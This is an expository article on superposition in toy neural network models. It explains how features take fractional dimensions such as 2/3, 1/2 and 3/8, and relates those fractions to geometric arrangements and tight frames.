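# Fractional feature dimensionality and tegum products in toy models of superposition

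## The toy model and how it stores more features than it has dimensions

Superposition is when a neural network layer stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as a floppy ear in a photograph, and the layer represents it as a direction in the space of its activations (the list of numbers the layer computes for each input). A space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, so if a layer stores more than m features, some of their directions must overlap. Researchers became interested in superposition because it would explain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things and are therefore hard to interpret.

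The clearest evidence that networks can do this comes from very small ones. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, published in September 2022, Elhage, Hume and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, trained such networks on artificial data whose features they knew in advance. They found more features in the hidden layer than it had dimensions. Unexpectedly, the overlapping features formed regular shapes such as triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra, and each feature took up one of a few fractions of a dimension: 3/4, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 or 3/8. Some of this structure seemed to them "too elegant to be true", and they thought it probably depended partly on the particular model they had built.

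### The data and the model

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real network, so the experiments use invented ones. Each input is a list x of n numbers, and each number x_i is one feature. A feature is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The density, 1 − S, is the probability that a feature is active. Sparsity imitates natural data, where most positions in an image contain no dog's head and most words have nothing to do with music. Elhage and colleagues call the choice of a uniform distribution arbitrary.

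The model squeezes the n numbers into m hidden dimensions, with m smaller than n, and then tries to restore them:

h = Wx

x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here W is a matrix of weights with m rows and n columns, Wᵀ is its transpose, and b is a list of n adjustable constants, the bias. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest alone. Training adjusts W and b to lower the squared error between input and output,

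L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x'ᵢ)²

where the first sum runs over inputs and the importance Iᵢ sets how heavily an error on feature i counts. The same matrix serves for compression and, transposed, for decoding. This removes any doubt about which hidden direction belongs to which feature: it is the column W_i. An input with several active features produces the sum of their columns, each multiplied by the feature's value.

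Decoding takes the inner product of that sum with each column in turn. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, write the result for feature i as three parts inside the ReLU:

x'ᵢ = ReLU( ‖Wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ )

The first part is the signal. It is at full strength when the column has length 1 and disappears when the column has length 0, which is how the model leaves a feature out. The second part is interference, the false signal that other active features produce in the output for feature i. Perpendicular columns have an inner product of zero, so they do not interfere. Interference is positive when the angle between columns is acute and negative when it is obtuse.

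Columns can overlap so much that the features can't be recovered. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), therefore uses a definition of superposition that requires both that the directions overlap and that a single decoder recovers every feature to within a stated tolerance.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has n = 2 features and m = 1 hidden dimension. The hidden layer is a single number, h, and the relevant weights are W = [1, −1], so the first feature increases h and the second decreases it. Then h = x₁ − x₂, and with zero bias the two outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

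| Input (x₁, x₂) | Hidden value h | Before the ReLU | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0) | 0.7 | (0.7, −0.7) | (0.7, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 0.4) | −0.4 | (−0.4, 0.4) | (0, 0.4) | 0 |
| (0.7, 0.4) | 0.3 | (0.3, −0.3) | (0.3, 0) | 0.32 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0.50 |

When only one feature is active, the reconstruction is perfect because the false signal to the inactive feature is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero. When both are active, the larger feature's output is too small by the value of the smaller, and the smaller feature's output is zero. If the two features are equal, both outputs are zero.

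Two features on opposite directions of one line form an antipodal pair, or digon. The pair produces error only when both features are active, which happens with probability (1 − S)². Averaging the squared error over two uniform values gives 1/3, so the expected loss is (1 − S)²/3. The alternative, W = [1, 0], stores the first feature perfectly and does not store the second. The bias can then supply the second feature's average value, which leaves an error equal to its variance, (1 − S)/3 − (1 − S)²/4. For these weights and equally important features, the antipodal pair has the lower loss whenever the density, 1 − S, is below 4/7. At a density of 0.1, its loss is about 0.0033, compared with 0.031 for the alternative.

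Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this size, varying the sparsity and the relative importance of the second feature, and compared the results with closed-form losses for the candidate weights. Superposition appeared in the sparse region in both the trained networks and the calculations. In a comment published with their results, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the version without a bias exactly and found another solution at low sparsity, beyond those candidates, in which both weights are close to +1/√2. He called it the "confused feature" regime, because the hidden number is then roughly proportional to the sum of the two features, which makes them indistinguishable in the output. The best weights can also differ somewhat in size from ±1, so 4/7 is the crossing point of two idealised solutions and only approximately that of trained ones.

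### Why a linear model gains nothing from extra features

Without the ReLU, the false signal of −0.7 in the first row of the table would stay in the output and add to the loss every time a single feature was active. Sparse inputs would not prevent this kind of error.

The general argument is short. In the linear model x' = WᵀWx + b, the best bias takes care of the features' average values, so that only the deviations from the average remain to be reconstructed. If the features are independent, equally important and have the same variance σ², the expected loss is

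σ² [ Σᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)² ]

Elhage and colleagues reach an expression of the same form by adapting Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli's 2013 study of networks without activation functions, *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*. They call the first sum feature benefit, since it shrinks as the model represents more features, and the second interference. In the two-feature case, the bracket reduces to 1 + (1 − r)², where r is the sum of the two squared weights. For W = [1, 0], r is 1 and the bracket equals 1. For the antipodal pair W = [1, −1], r is 2 and the bracket equals 2, the same as when the model stores nothing. The bracket is larger for the antipodal pair because the added interference outweighs the gain from representing the second feature.

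For larger models, the bracket measures how far WᵀW is from the n-by-n identity matrix, which returns every input unchanged. WᵀW has rank at most m because it passes every input through m dimensions, and any matrix of rank at most m is at least n − m from the identity on this measure. Storing m features in perpendicular directions and dropping the others achieves that minimum. Shi and colleagues give the same lower bound for linear decoders with a separate weight matrix, so the limit does not come from sharing W.

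When the features are equally important, several solutions tie for the lowest loss. W = [1/√2, −1/√2] also reaches the minimum by keeping half of each feature, but this only spreads one feature's worth of storage over two. Unequal importance breaks the tie. Elhage and colleagues trained linear models with 20 features of decreasing importance and 5 hidden dimensions, and these always kept the five most important features, much as principal component analysis keeps the directions along which data vary most. Sparsity made no difference to the solution, because it enters the formula above only through σ², which rescales the loss without moving its minimum.

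Shi and colleagues compare the two kinds of decoder on the antipodal pair, using features that are either 0 or 1. As the features become rarer, the share of each feature's variance that the ReLU decoder explains approaches 100%. The best linear decoder, given the same hidden number, explains half the variance no matter how rare the features are.

The word "never" depends on two assumptions: that the features are independent, and that errors on inactive features count. If the features are so strongly correlated that the data occupy only m dimensions, a linear model can reconstruct all n of them, and the overlap between columns helps because each feature carries information about the others. Prieto and colleagues call this linear superposition, and in one of their experiments a linear model placed 12 cyclically correlated features around a circle. Roe and Goldstein (2025), in *alternative models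 of superposition*, dropped the second assumption by scoring a linear model only on one target feature per input. Their model assigned 100 features directions in a plane, and when the features were tested one at a time, 31 of them produced the highest output in their own position. They spent about 30 hours on the work and say they have little confidence in it, and a commenter objected that such a loss makes the task far too easy. Neither exception applies to the basic 2022 model, where the features are independent and every false signal adds to the loss.

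### Three features in a plane and the Gram matrix

With more than two features it helps to collect all the inner products in one table. This is the Gram matrix WᵀW, which Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, describe as the classic tool for studying interference. Take three features in two hidden dimensions, with columns of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another:

W₁ = (1, 0), W₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), W₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

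The points form an equilateral triangle, and their Gram matrix is

| | W₁ | W₂ | W₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **W₁** | 1 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| **W₂** | −1/2 | 1 | −1/2 |
| **W₃** | −1/2 | −1/2 | 1 |

Each column of the table is the response to one feature. The diagonal entries are the squared lengths, which carry the signal, and the other entries are the interference. If feature 1 alone is active with value 0.8, the outputs before the ReLU are 0.8, −0.4 and −0.4. The ReLU sets the two negative numbers to zero, so the reconstruction is exact. The same holds for any single feature at any strength.

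When two features are active at full strength, the values before the ReLU are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so both features come out at half their value and the third correctly stays at zero. Three equally active features add up to the zero vector, which an empty input also produces. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates such collisions with colours, taking the three columns as red, green and blue. A dark red (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon pink (1, 2/3, 2/3) land on the same point of the plane, so no decoder could separate them. If at most two of the three primaries are present, as in sparse data, the point determines the colour.

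The model's output depends on W only through the Gram matrix WᵀW, which stays the same when all the columns of W are rotated together. If the feature directions form a triangle, for example, rotating the triangle doesn't change the function the model computes. Since only the shape matters, it makes sense to ask which shapes training produces.

### What a negative bias can remove

In the triangle every interference is negative, so the ReLU alone removes it. At most four directions fit in a plane without any two forming an acute angle, so a fifth feature introduces positive interference. Elhage and colleagues saw the effect when they trained models with five features of varying importance in two dimensions. With dense features, the models stored only the two most important ones, in perpendicular directions. At 80% sparsity they stored four, as two antipodal pairs, and at 90% they stored all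 five, as a pentagon.

Neighbouring corners of a regular pentagon lie 72 degrees apart, and two unit vectors at that angle have an inner product of about 0.31. One fully active feature therefore makes each of its two neighbours appear about 31% active, even when no other feature is active. In sparse data, inputs with one active feature are much more common than inputs with several. Roe and Goldstein point out that with five features at a density of 0.05, about 20% of inputs contain exactly one active feature and only about 2% contain more.

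A negative bias lowers every output by a constant before the ReLU, which removes small false signals by pushing them below zero. It reduces the true signal by the same amount, and longer columns can only partly make up for this. To reduce the outputs of both neighbours in the pentagon to zero, the model would need a bias of about −0.45 and squared column lengths of about 1.45. A feature with value 1 would then come out as 1, but a value of 0.5 would come out as 0.28, and anything below 0.31 would come out as 0. Elhage and colleagues report only a slight negative bias in their trained pentagons, with somewhat longer columns, which is why the corners do not sit on the circle of radius 1.

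### Uniform superposition

In most of the examples so far, importance determined which features the model kept. The result about fractions comes from a simpler setting that Elhage and colleagues call uniform superposition, where all features are equally important, equally sparse and independent. The importances Iᵢ can then all be set to 1. If the trained columns still fall into distinct groups, with different amounts of room for the features in each, the cause cannot be a difference between features that the experimenters built into the data.

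Elhage and colleagues started with uniform features, though they acknowledge that features in real networks are almost certainly not uniform. The uniform case is easier to reason about and leaves only the number of features n, the number of hidden dimensions m and the sparsity S to vary. They trained models across a range of sparsities and computed each feature's dimensionality, the share of a hidden dimension it takes up.

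## How the fraction is measured and where the values cluster

The main experiment has n = 400 features and m = 30 hidden dimensions, and the sparsity S varies between models. Elhage and colleagues found that n doesn't affect how many features a model learns, as long as n is much larger than m. They also found that doubling m doubles the number of learned features, so they tracked the ratio between the two.

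### Counting the learned features

The squared Frobenius norm of W, written ‖W‖_F², is the sum of the squares of its 12,000 entries and roughly equals the number of features a model has learned. This is because the column W_i has a squared length near 1 if the model represents feature i and near 0 if it does not, and the squared lengths of all 400 columns add up to ‖W‖_F². For example, a model that keeps 45 features at length 1 and drops the other 355 has ‖W‖_F² = 45.

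The method relies on dropped features having very short columns. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which studies the same kind of model, confirms that the lengths of these columns are at or near 0 where the loss is lowest. The count is still approximate because the length of a learned feature's column can differ somewhat from 1.

Dividing the number of hidden dimensions by this count gives the average number of dimensions per feature:

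D* = m / ‖W‖_F²

If each learned feature has a dimension to itself, D* is 1. It falls below 1 when the model stores more features than it has dimensions. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses the inverse of D*, features per dimension, as a baseline for testing a different measure, but notes that Elhage and colleagues did not intend D* as a general measure of superposition. D* suits the uniform setting, where every feature counts equally.

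D* falls as features become sparser, because sparser features allow more superposition. Nelson Elhage, who made the first of these plots, found that the curve has flat stretches at 1 and at 1/2, where making the features sparser does not change how many the model learns.

At the plateau of 1/2, ‖W‖_F² is 60, since 30/60 = 1/2. The model has learned 60 features and dropped the other 340. Elhage and colleagues examined the weights and found that the learned features formed digons, with one pair in each hidden dimension. They attribute the plateau to digons working so well that the model uses them over a wide range of sparsities.

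The two-feature calculation in the previous section helps explain why the curve has two plateaus. Suppose each hidden dimension can hold either one feature or a digon. With idealised weights, the digon has the lower loss below a density of 4/7. This threshold is the same for all 30 dimensions, so they should all switch at the same density, and D* should drop straight from 1 to 1/2. Trained models have more than these two options, so the real curve may not drop as abruptly or at exactly that density.

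Different arrangements of features can have the same average. When D* = 2/3, the model has learned 45 features, but these could form 15 triangles in 15 perpendicular planes, or 15 of them could each have their own dimension while the other 30 form digons. To tell these cases apart, Elhage and colleagues needed a measure for individual features.

### The dimensionality of one feature

Chris Olah, another of the 2022 report's authors, introduced the definition they used. The dimensionality of feature i is

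D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵ_i · Wⱼ)²

where Ŵ_i is the column W_i scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all features, including i itself.

The numerator measures how fully the model represents the feature. In the denominator, Ŵ_i · Wⱼ is the length of column j's projection onto the line through W_i, with a minus sign if the projection points opposite to W_i. A column perpendicular to W_i adds nothing to the sum, and a column of length 1 along the same line adds 1. Elhage and colleagues describe the sum as measuring "how many features share the dimension it is embedded in". The term for j = i is ‖W_i‖², so the denominator is at least as large as the numerator, and D_i lies between 0 and 1.

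A feature with a dedicated dimension has a column of length 1 perpendicular to all the others. Its own term in the sum is 1 and the rest are 0, so D_i = 1/(1 + 0) = 1.

In a digon, the two features' columns have length 1 and point in opposite directions, so their inner product is −1 and its square is 1. If all other columns are perpendicular to these two, D_i = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 for both features.

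A feature that the model has not learned has a numerator close to 0, while the other features still project onto its direction and add to the denominator. For example, a column of length 0.01 might sit in a space filled by 30 perpendicular digons. The squared projections of the 60 learned features onto any direction sum to 2, so the column's dimensionality is 0.0001/2.0001, or about 0.00005. A column of zero length has no direction, so the formula gives 0/0, and the natural convention is to count its dimensionality as 0. Ivanov and colleagues point out that random starting weights avoid this case with probability 1.

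Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by ‖W_i‖² gives the form that Ivanov and colleagues use:

D_i = ‖W_i‖⁴ / Σⱼ (W_i · Wⱼ)²

In this form, D_i can be computed directly from the Gram matrix WᵀW by squaring the diagonal entry of row i and dividing by the sum of the squares of all entries in that row. For a digon, the row contains 1, −1 and zeros elsewhere, which again gives 1/2. Ivanov and colleagues compare this version to a signal-to-noise ratio, since the diagonal entry is the signal and the other entries are the interference.

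A single hidden dimension with two features is enough to show how D_i and D* differ:

| Weights W | ‖W‖_F² | D* | D₁ | D₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 0] | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| [1, −1] | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| [1, −1/2] | 1.25 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| [1/√2, −1/√2] | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| [1/√2, 1/√2] | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The row for [1, −1/2] is one point in a continuous range. As the second weight moves from −1 to 0, D₁ rises smoothly from 1/2 to 1 and D₂ falls from 1/2 to 0. The definition does not favour 2/3 over 0.61, so if the values from trained models cluster at a few fractions, the clusters come from training.

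The weights [1/√2, −1/√2] give the same dimensionalities as a full-strength digon because multiplying every column by the same number leaves D_i unchanged. D* does change, because it depends on the columns' absolute lengths. The two measures therefore differ in trained pentagons, whose columns are somewhat longer than 1. If all five columns in a plane had a squared length of 1.1, D* would be 2/5.5, or about 0.36, while each feature's dimensionality would still be exactly 0.4.

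The last row is McGrath's "confused feature" solution, with both features pointing the same way. Squaring removes the sign of the inner product, so each feature has dimensionality 1/2, as in a digon. Telling the two solutions apart requires checking the weights to see whether the directions are opposite.

### Where the values fall

Elhage and colleagues computed D_i for every feature in the models at each sparsity level and plotted the values as points over the D* curve. The points gathered along horizontal lines at a few fractions. The average had shown only two plateaus, but the individual features fell at six values:

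| D_i | Decimal | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 0.75 | Tetrahedron, a pyramid with four identical triangular faces |
| 2/3 | 0.667 | Equilateral triangle |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | Digon, two opposite points on a line |
| 2/5 | 0.4 | Regular pentagon |
| 3/8 | 0.375 | Square antiprism, two parallel squares with one turned by 45 degrees |
| 0 | 0 | None, because the model has not learned the feature |

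To see which arrangement produced each fraction, Elhage and colleagues drew graphs for a few of the models. They drew each feature as a dot and joined two dots with a line if their columns were not perpendicular, giving the line a weight based on the size of the inner product. A digon appears as two dots joined only to each other, and a triangle as three. Each fraction corresponded to one arrangement, whose geometry accounts for the fraction's value.

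The sloping parts of the D* curve can come from changes in the mixture of these arrangements. Suppose a model has 10 pentagons in 20 of its dimensions and 10 digons in the other 10. It has learned 70 features in 30 dimensions, so D* is 30/70, or about 0.43. The 50 features in pentagons each have dimensionality 2/5 and the 20 in digons each have 1/2, so no feature is at 0.43. Replacing two digons with a pentagon adds one feature and lowers D* slightly, but every learned feature still has a dimensionality of 2/5 or 1/2.

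Elhage and colleagues had earlier described three possible outcomes for a feature: the model leaves it out, gives it a dedicated dimension, or stores it in superposition. The new plot showed that superposition has several distinct states. They compared this to ice, which most people think of as a single phase of water but which has many crystal structures. They also saw a very vague resemblance between the plateaus in D* and the fractional quantum Hall effect, in which the electrical resistance of a thin layer of electrons stays constant at certain fractional values as the magnetic field changes.

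### How solid the clusters are

The evidence for the clusters is a scatter plot with lines drawn where the points are dense. Elhage and colleagues report neither a count of the points between the lines nor a statistical test of the clustering. Shi and colleagues note in their survey that Elhage and colleagues treat the detailed catalogue of shapes in their 2022 report as tentative.

The result held up when others repeated the work. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replicated the plot for uniform features. Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI obtained similar plots of feature dimensionality and described the results as surprisingly easy to replicate. Spencer Becker-Kahn, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, found a consistent picture in very small models. They all wrote their own code from an early draft of the report, so a bug in the original program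 is unlikely to explain the result.

How cleanly the points cluster depends on the setup. In a comment published with the report, Tom Henighan and Chris Olah wrote that the structure often seems cleaner when there is more "pressure", with more features competing for the available dimensions. Pressure is high in a model with 400 features and 30 dimensions, for example. The effect was especially clear at high sparsity, and longer training also seemed to help. Their investigation was brief, and they said that understanding the effect would take more work. If they are right, then even when the number of features is much larger than m, changing it may not affect how many features the model learns, but it does affect how neatly the model arranges them.

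Stopping training too early can also produce misleading results. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a set of models with 20 hidden dimensions, between one and eight features per dimension, and sparsities up to 0.99. In one configuration, the features appeared to be in superposition even though nothing forced them to share dimensions. This happened because very sparse features appear in few training batches and the model learns them slowly, so a number of training steps that was enough for dense features was too few for sparse ones. Intermediate values of D_i at high sparsity can therefore come from unfinished training, and anyone repeating the 400-feature experiment would need to rule this out before interpreting the points between the lines.

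### Why there is no line at 1

The D* curve has a plateau at 1, but the individual features do not form a clear line there. Elhage and colleagues believe they would if the features were distinguishable from other directions when the data are dense.

At zero sparsity, every feature is active in every input. A network of this size can keep its outputs close to the features' average value of 1/2, far enough from zero that the ReLU hardly ever changes them. The model then behaves like the linear model in the previous section, and it minimizes the loss by preserving 30 perpendicular directions in the 400-dimensional input space. Because all features have the same variance and importance, any 30 perpendicular directions give the same loss, whether they are individual features or mixtures of all the features. Training therefore doesn't favor the individual features.

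The arithmetic shows where the points go instead. When a linear model preserves 30 perpendicular directions perfectly, its matrix WᵀW is a projection: applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. For a projection, the squares in row i add up to the diagonal entry ‖W_i‖². The formula for dimensionality then reduces to

D_i = ‖W_i‖⁴ / ‖W_i‖² = ‖W_i‖²

The squared lengths add up to 30, so D* = 30/30 = 1 whichever directions the model has preserved. This is why Elhage and colleagues could use D* even for dense data. D_i does depend on the directions. If they are individual features, 30 features have D_i = 1 and 370 have D_i = 0. If they are mixtures of all the features, the 30 dimensions are spread over 400 features, and the average D_i is 30/400 = 0.075.

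A low D_i can therefore mean either that the model dropped the feature or that it spread a little of its capacity over many features. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* separates the two cases by also checking the column's length. It counts a feature as dedicated when D_i is above 0.9 and as superposed when D_i is between 0.1 and 0.9. Below 0.1, it counts the feature as dropped if ‖W_i‖² is also below 0.1, and as diffusely shared otherwise. These thresholds would not work for the 400-feature model on dense data, where D_i and ‖W_i‖² both average 0.075. The average feature would count as dropped, although the model retains as much of it as of any other.

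### The missing line at 3/5

Some of the shapes in the table are also solutions to the Thomson problem, the physics problem of arranging electrons on a sphere to minimise their mutual repulsion. Four electrons form a tetrahedron and eight form a square antiprism. Five form a triangular bipyramid, with three points in a triangle around the equator and one at each pole. Five features in three dimensions have 3/5 of a dimension each on average, so one might look for a line at 3/5.

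Where Elhage and colleagues expected a line at 3/5, they found points at 2/3 and 1/2. Three features at 2/3 and two at 1/2 add up to 3, so the average over the five is still 3/5. These are the dimensionalities of features in a separate triangle and digon. The line through the bipyramid's poles is perpendicular to the plane of its triangle, so the polar features and the equatorial ones don't interfere. This suggested that larger arrangements split into smaller ones in perpendicular spaces.

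A line at 3/5 would have been geometrically possible. Five directions in three dimensions can each have exactly that dimensionality. To construct them, place a regular pentagon with corners at distance 1 from its centre, and raise it above the origin by 1/√2, so that the five directions spread out like the ribs of an umbrella. After scaling the columns to length 1, each has an inner product of about 0.54 with its two neighbours and about −0.21 with the other two. Its dimensionality is

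D_i = 1 / (1 + 2 × 0.54² + 2 × 0.21²) ≈ 0.60

This arrangement divides the three dimensions equally, but it has a lot of positive interference. Without a bias, a single active feature would make each of its two neighbours appear 54% active. The bipyramid divides the dimensions less evenly, but the inner product of any two different features is zero or negative, so the ReLU removes every false signal when only one feature is active.

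## Why each shape gives its fraction

The five ribs of the umbrella have 3/5 of a dimension each because five vectors share three dimensions equally. The same division explains the observed fractions. A triangle has three features in two dimensions, so each gets 2/3, and a pentagon has five features in two dimensions, so each gets 2/5. The division fails for the triangular bipyramid, which also has five features in three dimensions, but none with dimensionality 3/5. It works when the vectors have the same length and form a tight frame, which means they fill their space equally in every direction.

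### Tight frames and the d/N rule

To measure how much of a set of vectors w₁, …, w_N lies along some direction, take a vector u of length 1 in that direction and add up the squared projections:

Σⱼ (u · wⱼ)²

The set is a tight frame if this sum has the same value, A, for every u. In the equilateral triangle from the first section, the sum along the horizontal axis is 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 3/2, and along the vertical axis it is 0 + 3/4 + 3/4 = 3/2. Every other direction in the plane also gives 3/2. In the bipyramid, the sum is 2 along the line through the poles but only 3/2 in the plane of the triangle, so the bipyramid is not a tight frame.

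Ivanitskiy and colleagues write the condition as WWᵀ = A·I, where I is the identity matrix. The matrix F = WWᵀ is called the frame operator, and uᵀFu is the sum of squared projections onto u. The denominator of D_i is this sum with u in the direction of feature i.

For N vectors of length 1 that form a tight frame in d dimensions, the value of D_i follows in three steps:

1. By definition, Σⱼ (u · wⱼ)² = A for every direction u.
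2. Add this equation over d perpendicular directions. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared projections of each vector add up to its squared length, which is 1. The total is therefore N = dA, so A = N/d.
3. Choose u = w_i. Then Σⱼ (w_i · wⱼ)² = N/d, and D_i = 1/(N/d) = d/N.

Ivanov and colleagues give the same proof in matrix form, with F = (N/d)I. The sum in the third step runs only over the vectors in the shape, which is enough in a larger network as long as all the other columns are perpendicular to the shape or have length close to zero.

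The corner of a cube helps visualize why a feature in a triangle has dimensionality 2/3. Three edges meet there at right angles, so each has a dimension to itself. Viewed along the diagonal from that corner to the opposite one, the edges appear in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. An edge of length 1 has length √(2/3) when projected onto that plane, and the square of this length is 2/3. Elhage and colleagues describe the general construction, in which projecting n perpendicular unit vectors along the direction (1, 1, …, 1) produces a simplex, such as a digon, triangle or tetrahedron.

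The shadow picture applies to other tight frames too. *Topics on mathematical crystallography* (Sunada, 2014) shows that any tight frame with A = 1 is the projection of N perpendicular unit vectors from an N-dimensional space. The squared lengths of the shadows add up to d, so if they are equally long, each has a squared length of d/N.

Sunada also gives a test for tightness that needs no inner products. The directions with the largest sum form a subspace, and every symmetry of the set of vectors maps that subspace onto itself. If no line, plane or other subspace smaller than the whole space has this property, all directions have the same sum and the set is a tight frame. Turning a regular pentagon by 72 degrees leaves it unchanged but moves every line through its centre, so the pentagon is a tight frame. The same argument covers all regular polygons with at least three corners and all five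 Platonic solids. It does not cover the square antiprism, because every symmetry of that shape maps its vertical axis onto itself.

### The fractions computed from the angles

The inner products give the same fractions without using the rule. In a simplex, all N = d + 1 vectors have length 1 and add up to zero, and every pair has the same inner product, c. Taking the inner product of one vector with the sum gives 1 + dc = 0, so c = −1/d. The squared inner products then add up to

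1 + d × (1/d²) = (d + 1)/d

and D_i = d/(d + 1). This is 1/2 for the digon, 2/3 for the triangle and 3/4 for the tetrahedron.

In a regular pentagon, each feature has two neighbours at 72 degrees and two other features at 144 degrees. The cosines of these angles are (√5 − 1)/4, about 0.309, and −(√5 + 1)/4, about −0.809. Their squares add up to 3/4. Each cosine occurs twice, so the full sum is 1 + 2 × 3/4 = 5/2, and D_i = 2/5.

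| Shape | Features N | Dimensions d | Inner products with the other features | Sum of squares, including the feature itself | D_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digon | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | −1/2 (twice) | 3/2 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | −1/3 (three times) | 4/3 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 0.309 (twice), −0.809 (twice) | 5/2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism with z² = 1/3 | 8 | 3 | 1/3 (twice), −1/3 (once), 0.138 (twice), −0.805 (twice) | 8/3 | 3/8 |

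Ivanitskiy and colleagues call the first three shapes equiangular tight frames, in which the inner products of different vectors all have the same size. A shape gives its fraction as long as each feature's squared inner products have the right total, and the pentagon and the antiprism meet this condition without equal angles.

### The height of the square antiprism

The last row of the table holds for only one version of the square antiprism. If the eight corners lie on a sphere of radius 1, with one square at height z and the other at height −z, every corner is √(1 − z²) from the vertical axis. Changing z moves the squares closer together or further apart but keeps the same symmetry, so symmetry does not determine z.

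The frame operator makes the calculation short. Along any horizontal direction, the squared projections of the eight corners add up to 4(1 − z²). Along the vertical axis they add up to 8z². Each corner has a horizontal part with squared length 1 − z² and a vertical part with squared length z². The cross terms between the two parts cancel because both squares are centred on the axis. The sum of squared inner products for each corner is therefore

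(1 − z²) × 4(1 − z²) + z² × 8z² = 4(1 − z²)² + 8z⁴

and

D_i = 1 / (4(1 − z²)² + 8z⁴)

The same formula follows from the individual inner products, which Kryvonos, Liehr and Taylor (2026) list in *Energy minimization for eight points on the sphere* in terms of a = z². A corner has inner product a with each of its two neighbours in its own square and 2a − 1 with the opposite corner of that square. Its inner products with the corners of the other square are −a + (1 − a)/√2 for the two nearer ones and −a − (1 − a)/√2 for the two further ones. Squaring the inner product with each of the other seven corners and adding 1 for the corner itself gives a total of 4 − 8a + 12a², which is the denominator above multiplied out.

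The antiprism is a tight frame when the horizontal and vertical sums are equal, so 4(1 − z²) = 8z², which gives z² = 1/3 and D_i = 3/8. D_i is smaller at every other height because the denominator equals 8/3 + 12(z² − 1/3)². At z = 0, for example, the two squares merge into a regular octagon, and the formula gives 1/4, as the rule does for eight features in two dimensions.

A more general result explains why 3/8 is the maximum. According to *Minimization of the Probabilistic p-frame Potential* (2011), the squared inner products between all pairs of N unit vectors in d dimensions, counting each vector with itself, add up to at least N²/d when N is at least d. Only tight frames reach this minimum. Each feature with a unit vector contributes 1/D_i to the sum. If all corners of a shape are equivalent, as they are in an antiprism, no feature can have a dimensionality above d/N, which is 3/8 here,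 and the features reach that limit only when the shape is a tight frame.

Several heights have some claim to be the natural one:

| Antiprism | z² | D_i |
|---|---|---|
| Tight frame | 0.333 | 0.375 |
| Lowest energy for eight electric charges | 0.314 | 0.374 |
| Smallest sum of squared positive inner products | 0.308 | 0.374 |
| All edges equal | 0.261 | 0.366 |

The second row is the solution to the Thomson problem for eight charges, which Kryvonos and colleagues prove is a square antiprism rather than a cube. They also show that the antiprism's best height depends on how quickly the repulsion weakens with distance.

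The third row is closer to the toy model, where only positive inner products cause false signals when one feature is active and the bias is zero. Among antiprisms, the sum of the squares of these positive inner products is smallest when z² is about 0.308. A trained network also has a bias and receives inputs with several active features, so its antiprisms may have a somewhat different height.

The last row is the uniform square antiprism, in which the edges of the squares are the same length as the edges joining the two squares. Equating the two lengths gives 4z² = √2(1 − z²), so z² = (2√2 − 1)/7, or about 0.261. This arrangement also maximizes the distance between the closest pair of points.

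On a scatter plot, 0.374 and 0.375 would look the same. The equal-edged antiprism would be about 0.009 below the line at 3/8, roughly a third of the distance between that line and the one at 2/5. A cluster close to 3/8 is therefore good evidence that eight features share three dimensions almost evenly, but one would have to measure the height of the squares in the trained weights to establish that they share them exactly evenly.

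### Different shapes with the same fraction

The antiprism formula doesn't contain the angle between the two squares. Turning the upper square of an antiprism with z² = 1/3 by 45 degrees produces a cube, and the dimensionality stays at 3/8 throughout. In the cube, a feature has inner products of 1 with itself, 1/3 with three others, −1/3 with another three and −1 with the opposite corner, so the squares add up to 1 + 3/9 + 3/9 + 1 = 8/3. Ivanov and colleagues note that the rule cannot distinguish the cube from the antiprism. However, the two shapes differ in their positive interference, which affects the training loss.

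Digons, squares and octahedra all have a dimensionality of 1/2, because the corners of a square form two perpendicular digons and those of a regular octahedron form three. Some groups at 1/2 contain no digons. A regular icosahedron, the Platonic solid with 12 corners, has six diagonals through its centre. Taking one end of each gives six unit vectors in three dimensions, and any two of them have an inner product of either 1/√5 or −1/√5. For each vector, the squared inner products with all six, including itself, add up to 1 + 5 × 1/5 = 2, so D_i is again 1/2. In the graphs that Elhage and colleagues drew, this group would appear as six dots with a line between every pair, whereas three digons would appear as three separate pairs.

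Reversing a vector also leaves every dimensionality unchanged, because the formula squares the inner products. If one vector of the equilateral triangle is reversed, the three vectors point at 0, 60 and 120 degrees. They still form a tight frame, and each still has dimensionality 2/3, but two of the three pairs now have a positive inner product of 1/2. These vectors would be a poor choice for the toy model because a single active feature would make at least one other feature appear half active, which never happens in the equilateral triangle.

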